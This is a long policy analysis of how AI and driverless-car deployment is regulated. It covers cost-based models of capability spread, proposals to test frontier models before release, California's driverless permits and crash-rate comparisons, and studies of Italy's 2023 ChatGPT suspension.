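Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, sets out an economic model of why such restrictions weaken. It works much like the break-even rule:

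1. Each actor places some value on a capability, v, and acquires it once v exceeds the cost of acquiring it, c.
2. After somebody has demonstrated the capability, c falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.
3. More actors therefore find it worth acquiring, while the number that the authorities are willing to tolerate may stay the same.
4. The authorities have to hold back everyone in this growing gap. If the burden outgrows what they can sustain, the restriction fails.

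An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a hacking capability costs $80 million to acquire today, and the cost halves every six months. Four hostile states value the capability at $500 million each, 20 large criminal groups at $10 million, 400 smaller gangs at $1 million and 10,000 individuals at $100,000. Holding back each actor costs the government $500,000 a year, and its budget is $50 million.

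| Months from now | Cost of the capability | Actors for whom it is worth acquiring | Yearly cost of holding them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 million | 4 | $2 million |
| 18 | $10 million | 24 | $12 million |
| 38 | $1 million | 424 | $212 million |
| 58 | $100,000 | 10,424 | $5.2 billion |

The government stays well within its budget for three years. Then the smaller gangs arrive and the bill rises to four times the budget, although the policy has not changed. Real actors would differ more in how they value the capability, so the bill would rise less suddenly.

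Export controls on chips, or rules about who may rent computing power, make a capability more expensive to acquire. If they quadruple the cost, it must halve two more times to reach any given level, so each later group acquires the capability 12 months later than the table shows. The four states would not be delayed, because they would still pay $320 million for something worth $500 million to them. Sytsma concludes that such controls delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

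Cheaper enforcement can hold actors back for longer. Suppose the government instead spends $20 million a year on inspecting cloud companies, plus $50,000 for each actor it holds back. Holding back 424 actors would then cost about $41 million, which it can afford. The budget would last until the individuals arrive, 20 months after the gangs.

Sytsma recommends using this time to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI becomes cheap. If an attack also required $2 million of laboratory equipment, and that price never fell, the gangs and individuals in the example would not find it worthwhile even with free AI. This advice fits biological weapons well, because making one takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Hacking needs much less. The closest thing it has to a scarce material is an unpatched computer, and defenders can make those scarcer only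 by patching.

Anthropic's prices show how fast costs can fall. In April, it planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. Mythos 5.2, a better model, now starts at $8. An attacker's costs may not fall in step with this price, but much the same progress in chips and algorithms lowers both.

### Testing before release

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a training-compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. The testers could work for a public agency or private organisations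 that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the government's power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

He did not want this in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew then, he writes, exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers only to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now thinks Mythos Preview has shown that the danger is real.

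The case for testing before release is strong when the harm is quick and hard to reverse. A developer can hold back one model for a month far more easily than 100,000 hospitals and water companies can replace their software in the same time. If the test comes after release, criminals may already have used the model, or copied it if the developer published its files.

Amodei would treat AI's products in the opposite way. He reports that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he fears that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. Regulators could decide now what evidence they would need to accept, for example, AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and then drop those tests as soon as the predictions were good enough. Under such a policy, a drug could reach patients a year sooner even if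 the model that helped discover it was released three months late.

The bargain is attractive, but a legislature could easily pass only half of it. If it required the tests and left drug approval unchanged, patients would get only the delay. The compute threshold also needs care. According to Kaplan, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Strengthening defences first

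Kapoor and Narayanan mainly reply that restriction keeps a capability scarce for a few months at most. Rivals can match the best models within that time, and nothing in AI is as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict openly published models and decide who could use the others. It would then have to do the same for the next dangerous technology.

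They cite the history of encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

They would rather spend the effort on resilience. Governments could fund AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, pay experts who report flaws, and have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever it comes from. Defences spread over many organisations also don't all fail at once, whereas a ban might if somebody discovered a much cheaper way to train models.

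The two positions are closer than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider export controls on chips a modest measure, though weak against misuse. Amodei wants models tested against a safety standard, which does not necessarily require keeping a capability scarce for years. The two sides disagree mainly over whether a government should have the power to forbid a release.

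Both sides can use the events of June as evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a legal power to block unsafe releases but objected to how the government had acted. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of what the company considered a minor weakness. Anthropic argued that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic lost sales, so its account may be biased, but Kapoor and Narayanan had warned of this kind of use of executive power. Amodei can answer that a statute with a published standard would have prevented it. He is probably right, although a statute would not make officials good judges of which weaknesses matter.

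Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience also has a political weakness. It needs money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has been poor at both. If the hospitals won't be ready anyway, a few months of restriction will mostly postpone the attacks. But a government that intends to help them needs those months even more. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first two months.

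### What delay costs

Suppose a new model would be worth $10 a month to each of 200 million people. Delaying its release by a month would cost them $2 billion. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, so the delay would be worth it if it prevented 0.4% of one year's losses. A delay could plausibly prevent that much for a model like Mythos Preview, but not for one only slightly better than those already on sale. The case for delay is weaker still if attackers can do the same damage with another company's model.

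A delay that covers only the dangerous skills burdens users much less. While Fable 5 is on sale, a novelist or an accountant loses almost nothing by not having Mythos 5. The delay mainly hurts programmers whose harmless requests the classifiers block and security staff without approval for the full version. During the June suspension, by contrast, everyone lost both models at first, and the public went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

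Ee and Kraprayoon also point out that managed access makes a developer's statements about its model hard to verify and divides organisations into those with the best tools and those without. The first partners were mostly large American firms, which already had some of the best security teams in the world.

### How long the buffer lasted and who used it

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models are about eight months behind the frontier. If that lag is counted from April, open models would match Mythos Preview's skills around now.

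Software makers have used the time to issue patches at record rates since June. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Not all of these patches resulted from Glasswing, since other AI models find flaws too. As of 3 November, officials had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

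Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers took automated hacking tools, originally built for testing defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers. The tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little, but for now they are easy to detect.

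The attackers do not appear to have had anything like Mythos. The NCSC found that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that the buffer lasted only five months, from April to September. They are better evidence about an earlier buffer, for simpler automated hacking, which had already closed while many organisations were still unprepared.

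Restricting Mythos could not have prevented these attacks, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. According to the NCSC, standard security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The weaknesses included a forgotten digital key and an unprotected connection between two systems, which organisations can fix without a frontier model. But the attacks are also a reason to keep Mythos restricted for now, because organisations that can't withstand attacks that use a cheap open model would do worse against a better one.

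The buffer therefore helped the organisations at the top of the software industry much more than those at the bottom. In June, when about 200 organisations were in the programme, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. It also reported that flaws were now being found faster than people could verify and patch them.

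Ee and Kraprayoon argue that governments should have a plan for the remaining organisations. Governments would decide which ones need help first, turn the models into tools that a water company can run, and send engineers to install them. An American health research agency is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. One team will test the tools on digital copies of hospital systems. A regulator could measure the effect of such help by tracking, for example, the share of hospitals that install an urgent patch within a week.

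That share will soon matter more. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, though few hospitals can test a patch that fast.

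## Driverless cars in the United States: permits by stage and place

In California, state agencies decide where driverless cars may go, whereas Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. A company needs separate permission for each stage of testing and each new area, so permits limit how fast the cars can spread. It is harder to tell whether companies would have expanded much faster without them.

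### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) dates the rules for testing with a driver to September 2014. From April 2018, companies could get permits to test or deploy cars without a driver. The DMV revised its requirements in April 2026.

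| Stage | Agency | What the company needs first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | A testing permit | No |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver | No |
| Driverless passenger pilot | CPUC | The DMV's driverless testing permit | No |
| Deployment | DMV | 50,000 test miles without a driver | Only with the CPUC's permit |
| Driverless passenger service | CPUC | The DMV's deployment permit | Yes |

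Companies must also prepare a safety case, which Sierra Daily News describes as a structured demonstration that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has parallel programmes for passenger services that keep a safety driver.

A permit to test with a driver covers all of California. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, a driverless permit covers only a named area and set conditions, called the operational design domain. A company might have permission to drive in San Francisco but not Sacramento, or on city streets but not freeways.

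Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement proves very little about safety. Where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car with three times that crash rate would still have a 57% chance of meeting the requirement without an injury crash. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, so a company would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate of them than human drivers. In practice, it can drive that far only by running a service, so most of the evidence comes after it gets the permit.

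The requirement of 50,000 miles per stage doesn't take long to meet, either. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that pace, its fleet covers 50,000 miles in under four hours. A newcomer with ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 50 days per stage.

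### The federal cap

The federal government regulates how vehicles are built. Its safety standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so they cover things like windscreen wipers and defrosters. To sell a vehicle that doesn't meet them, a manufacturer needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) explains that an exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two or three years. The manufacturer must show that the exempted vehicles are as safe as those that comply, and that the exemption is in the public interest.

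This is a literal cap on quantity, but it restricts only vehicles designed from the start to have no driver, which might be cheaper to run or carry more people. Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals and meet the standards, so Waymo can put as many on the road as the states allow. A manufacturer with a three-year exemption could sell at most 7,500 exempt vehicles, too few to justify a large factory. Exemptions can also be hard to get. General Motors asked for one in 2022 for the Origin, a vehicle without a steering wheel, and shelved it in 2024 without having received the exemption.

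The limit was still 2,500 in June 2026, though NHTSA was preparing new guidance to make applications easier. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a draft bill from Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the limit to 90,000. The best-known driverless-car bill, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), is a separate measure, and the table of contents in Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) lists no section on the limit. The SELF DRIVE Act advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), and would restrict the authority of state and local governments. But Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the parts of the transport bill the committee had passed contained no major provisions on driverless vehicles.

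A cap of 90,000 would be 36 times the current limit, which Congress set long before driverless cars existed. No fact about the safety of these cars justifies either number. A better cap would rise as evidence from the road accumulated. The SELF DRIVE Act could make that evidence harder to get. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and allowed commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

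### Two withdrawals

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet and run at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Within days Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in other states too.

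The suspension took Cruise's cars off the road almost overnight, and riders had other ways to travel. Restarting was much harder, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The suspension was meant to last until Cruise fixed its problems, but it contributed to a permanent exit that left San Francisco with one fewer competitor. Cruise's conduct was probably as much to blame as the length of the suspension.

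The DMV used a narrower measure against Waymo in November 2026. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways but let it continue on other streets. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California.

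This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides that year. In May, after similar incidents, the company suspended them and filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles. It returned to freeways in late July, and the fault recurred within about three months. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the new restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action has worked. The DMV should ask for more evidence than it had in July.

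When a permit is limited by place and conditions, the regulator can withdraw the dangerous part and leave the rest. But it also has to trust what the company tells it. The DMV could hardly have written a narrow restriction for Cruise while it believed the company was misleading it about what the cars did.

### How fast Waymo has grown

Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It now provides more than 500,000 a week. Weekly rides doubled about every five months until April 2025, then took about 19 months to double again.

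In November, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported 15 metropolitan areas with driverless service. Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but the recall implies a fleet of at least 3,871 vehicles.

California has five permit stages, yet it had about 357,000 of Waymo's weekly rides in September, well over half of the total. Texas is more permissive. It has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and bars its cities from regulating them, although a law passed in 2025 added a state authorisation. If permits were the main thing holding Waymo back, one would expect most of its rides to be in states like Texas. California's share shows that strict permits are compatible with fast growth, but not that they help, because the state also has large, dense cities and many customers who like new technology.

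Waymo also goes through stages where no law requires them. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) explains that in a new city, the company first maps the streets and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that in Dallas, the company carried people from a waiting list for six months before opening to everyone in August. It had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. In San Francisco, it kept a waiting list for ten months after it got permission to charge fares.

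The early history also suggests that technology caused most of the delay. Waymo first ran cars without drivers near Phoenix in 2017 but did not open the service to the public until 2020, even though Arizona required very little of it. In San Francisco, it began driverless rides for its staff in March 2022, almost four years after California first offered driverless permits. The CPUC allowed it to charge fares 17 months later. Permits can therefore explain at most 17 months of the wait there, and Waymo needed some of that time for testing anyway.

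Regulation may have mattered more in San Diego. The CPUC approved Waymo's expansion there in mid-August 2026, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the first public rides about two weeks later. Waymo was clearly ready and may have been waiting for the permit. But it launched in Denver and Tampa at the same time, so it may instead have planned all three launches for September.

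Cost is now at least as important. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Some of that comes from the division's other businesses. But Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider and needed remote help about four times per 100 rides. Many of these trips may still lose the company money.

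Requiring a human driver has a much larger effect than any of California's permit stages. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars with a trained specialist at the wheel of each, but state law did not allow a driverless service. Such a requirement keeps driverless adoption at zero no matter how safe the cars become. It also removes most of the savings, because the company has to pay for both the driver and the software. Some people support the requirement to protect drivers' jobs.

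### How the cars compare with human drivers

The largest comparison of driverless and human crashes comes from Waymo and covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

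By this method, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if three was low by chance and nine were typical, that would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found much the same. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes the study, which compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 crashes, and it ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.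 The study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

These results are strong, but they have limits:

- Many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, its 82% would be about 74%.
- The percentages depend heavily on the human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, but its estimate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% there and 71% in Phoenix.
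- Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that its cars drive only on roads it has already mapped. A good average on city streets says little about freeway construction zones.
- At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths over this distance, too few to measure the effect on deaths well.
- The comparison assumes that a person would otherwise have driven every mile. If only the 52% of miles with a rider replaced human driving, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 66%.

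None of this makes it plausible that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on city streets. The figures don't apply to other companies, whose cars have to be judged on their own safety records.

### What waiting costs

In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked how safe driverless cars should be before a country allows them. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in nearly every case over the shorter term and in every case over the longer term, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

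A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, close to the American figure. Suppose also that driverless cars are 10% safer than human drivers for the next five years and 75% safer after that. Once the country allows them, they do 2% of the driving in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on.

If the country allows driverless cars now, they save 1,200 lives in the first five years and 24,000 in the next five. If it waits five years for the better cars, they save 9,000 lives by the end of year ten. Early release saves 16,200 more lives, nearly all because many more cars are on the road by the time they become much safer, rather than because the early cars are slightly safer.

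The result therefore depends on early cars not setting back the adoption of later ones. Suppose a scandal at the end of year five leads to a two-year ban, after which adoption starts again from 2%. Early release then saves only 4,800 lives, fewer than waiting would have. In this example, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a scandal is above 79%. Cruise shows that the danger is real, although its suspension did not stop Waymo. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive of Uber, which plans to spend over $10 billion on driverless cars, wants them to spread more slowly and deliberately than AI has, to avoid a backlash.

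The arithmetic also favours early releases that most people would not accept. If the early cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, releasing them early would cause 1,200 extra deaths at first but still save 13,800 more lives overall than waiting. But a pedestrian killed in year two never agreed to take part and gains nothing from safer cars in year eight. A government can reasonably refuse early release for that reason, even if it would save more lives in total.

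Staged permits avoid much of the dilemma. While the cars are unproven, only a few are on the road, so society can learn about them at small risk. Once the evidence is good, each month of delay does more harm. Waymo estimated in a safety update that, at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, stopping them all for six months would mean about 23 more such crashes, or about 230 for a fleet ten times as large. By this standard, California is right to act quickly on freeway construction zones, but it would be wrong to hold up a proven service on city streets over paperwork.

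### Software that anyone can download

If somebody published Waymo's driving software, nobody could legally use it to run a driverless taxi in Los Angeles without a permit. California's permits cover the use of a car on public roads, where police can see it. Regulators can also require permits for using other AI in places they already license. For example, a hospital may need approval to use a downloaded model to read scans, first with a radiologist checking every result and later without one.

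Regulators can't restrict private use of AI by stage and place, as they do with driverless cars. A person who downloads a chatbot or a hacking tool doesn't need a road, a license plate or customers to use it, so a regulator can't confine it to one city or count how much people use it. The developer can't recall the files and may not hear about most failures, whereas Waymo's sensors record what happens in a crash.

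AI that runs on the developer's own computers is closer to a robotaxi, because the developer can admit users in stages, limit a risky feature to some countries, and withdraw it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But a staged release reveals less about deliberate misuse than about accidents. A robotaxi meets much the same traffic in its first thousand miles in San Francisco as in the next thousand, whereas a chatbot's first thousand users may all be honest even if later ones are not.

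A developer that wants to publish a model's files can still offer the model first as a hosted service, to a few users and then to many, and publish the files only if nothing serious goes wrong.

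## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and the cost of delay

OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a hosted service, so the company could withdraw it from all of Italy on 31 March 2023, four months after launch, and restore it on 28 April. Economists have used those four weeks to measure what people lose when a regulator interrupts their use of AI. They have used economic models to study the larger question of whether regulators should delay adoption in the first place.

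### What the regulator ordered

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted after a data breach on 20 March involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. In a statement reprinted by VareseNews (2023), the authority objected above all that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI had also failed to tell people that it was collecting the data. The Garante (2024) later restated two further grounds: some of ChatGPT's output was inaccurate, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

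None of these grounds depended on how capable ChatGPT was or how many people used it. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has no capability or user threshold, so the Garante could act long before ChatGPT came under the Digital Services Act.

The order restricted data processing, and OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users, as IRIS Merlin reports. The company asked for a meeting on 3 April and met the regulators by video two days later. On 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April for the service to return. The company had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, correct or erase false information about them, and ask Italian users their age. A plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign could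 follow in May.

OpenAI made the changes in time, within four weeks of losing the Italian market. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), it gave the additional information to people across Europe and in some cases beyond, so the suspension in one country changed the product for users elsewhere.

The formal case took much longer and achieved less. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to PPC Land (2026), the court found that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, not that OpenAI had obeyed the law. In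 cross-border cases, the GDPR gives the lead to the country where a company has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office in March 2023 but later opened one in Ireland.

### Programmers without ChatGPT

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of every public change. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They measured how Italian users' activity changed after the block, subtracted the change in the other two countries over the same days, and attributed the remainder to the block. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if activity in all three countries would have changed in the same way without the block.

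Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the daily chance of an Italian GitHub user releasing finished software fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the suspension, then recovered. They suggested that programmers had lost time finding ways around the block.

This result is weak. It applied only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, with a margin of error that ran from roughly a tenth of releases to nine tenths. It was the only one of the paper's 16 main estimates to reach the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 even if the block had no effect.

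The later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a very different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and counted a wider range of productive work. It found no significant change in Italian users' output overall, but users who opened their accounts in 2017 or later seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose 1.9 percentage points from 23.4%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

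Users with older accounts showed no clear change in total output, though they may have resolved fewer bug reports. When Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same project, the output of users with older accounts did fall.

One explanation for the newcomers' improvement is that ChatGPT was often wrong in early 2023. The paper cites research in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. Under the break-even rule, the mistakes may have harmed these users more than the tool helped them, but they used it anyway because they couldn't see the mistakes. If so, a large number of users would be poor evidence that people benefit. However, ChatGPT may instead have distracted the newcomers, and the age of an account is a crude measure of experience. Models have also become far better at programming since 2023, so the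 result is weak evidence about coding tools today.

*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. Together, the three papers suggest that the block had a modest effect on programmers, and that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on which outcome and which programmers are measured.

The suspension's effect was likely to be modest because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available, and Italians could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the suspension, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index, and they averaged 21 points above normal over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9%.

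These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT. If many did, the studies underestimate the harm a complete block would have done. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so the block probably affected office workers more than people programming at home.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined what investors thought the block would cost in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in Europe by industry, size and profitability. They counted firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to AI, because ChatGPT could help with many of their tasks.

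During the four weeks, shares in exposed Italian firms did 8.7% worse than shares in matched firms abroad, after adjusting for the same difference between other Italian firms and their matches. Within Italy, exposed firms trailed the others by only about 4%. The rest of the 8.7% arose because exposed firms abroad outperformed other firms there, and the method assumes that exposed Italian firms would have done the same without the suspension. Young and small firms also did worse than old and large ones. The Italian market as a whole did not react.

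An 8.7% loss is far more than four weeks' access could be worth. If a firm is worth 12.5 times its yearly profit, four weeks' profit is about 0.6% of its value. Even a firm that earned nothing in April should therefore have lost less than 1%. Investors must have feared longer restrictions or reacted to something else.

If investors had feared a long block, shares should have recovered when ChatGPT returned, but Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound over the next two months. They suggest that investors still worried about future regulation. Other news about a few large companies could also have driven the result, since the study gives more weight to larger firms. The researchers did rule out the possibility that exposed firms' shares simply overreact to bad news about Italy, because those shares did not fall more than others when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for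 Italian government debt in August 2022.

The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing, because the study compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms. Any news about a firm would have reached both groups. During the block, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast, relative to the foreign analysts. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI use and that forecasts became less accurate.

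A suspension this short can show how much existing users depended on a tool and how quickly they found substitutes, but not what a country loses by adopting AI years later than others. Factories gained most from electrification after their owners had rearranged them, and few Italian firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT in its first four months. None of these studies measured what Italians gained in privacy, so they cannot show whether the suspension was worthwhile.

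### Learning from time and learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of harm emerges over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, and society may be unable to stop using a technology that proves harmful. Waiting therefore gives society better information before it commits to the technology.

Gans instead makes the evidence depend on adoption. His model has two periods. Full adoption produces a benefit, b, in each period, and with probability μ it also causes damage, d, greater than b. In the first period, a share x of the possible adoption takes place. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period is also x, so society learns nothing if there is no adoption and is certain to learn the truth if adoption is full.

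If no harm appears, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

For example, suppose b is $10 billion a year and there is a 10% chance that d is $110 billion a year. The expected damage is $11 billion, so a year of full adoption loses $1 billion on average. A regulator who considered only that year would refuse to allow it. For simplicity, assume that there are only two years, that money counts equally in both, and that laboratory tests are perfect where they work.

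| How society learns of harm | Can it undo adoption? | Value of full adoption now | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | $8 billion | $0 | Adopt now |
| Through laboratory tests | Yes | $8 billion | $9 billion | Wait |
| Through use | No | −$2 billion | $0 | Try it on a limited scale |
| Through laboratory tests | No | −$2 billion | $9 billion | Wait |

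When society learns by using the technology and can undo adoption, it expects to lose $1 billion in the first year. There is a 90% chance that the technology then proves safe and brings $10 billion in the second year; otherwise, society stops using it. The expected total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = $8 billion. Waiting is worth nothing, because a year later society would know no more and would refuse again.

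With laboratory tests, waiting becomes the better choice. Adopting now is still worth $8 billion, but waiting is worth $9 billion because society gets the same information from the tests without the first year's expected loss.

If society learns through use but cannot undo adoption, a harmful technology costs it a net $100 billion in the second year as well. Full adoption now is then worth −$2 billion, while the best choice, 45% adoption in the first year, is worth about $1 billion. Partial adoption gives society a good chance of discovering the harm and limits how much of the technology it is stuck with. So even when adoption is irreversible and looks unfavorable at first, it can make sense to start on a limited scale.

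Policies that reduce the damage can also change whether it is better to adopt immediately or wait. If better defences cut d from $110 billion to $90 billion, adoption would produce an average gain of $1 billion in the first year. Adopting immediately would then be better whenever society could undo it, even if laboratory tests were available.

### Which assumption fits

Gans's assumption that learning depends on the share of people who adopt is too strong for many harms. In a country of 60 million, a trial with 1% of the population would include 600,000 people. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm about 60 people in the trial, and researchers who followed the participants could discover the problem. Releasing the chatbot to all 60 million people at once would reveal the problem little sooner and harm about 6,000.

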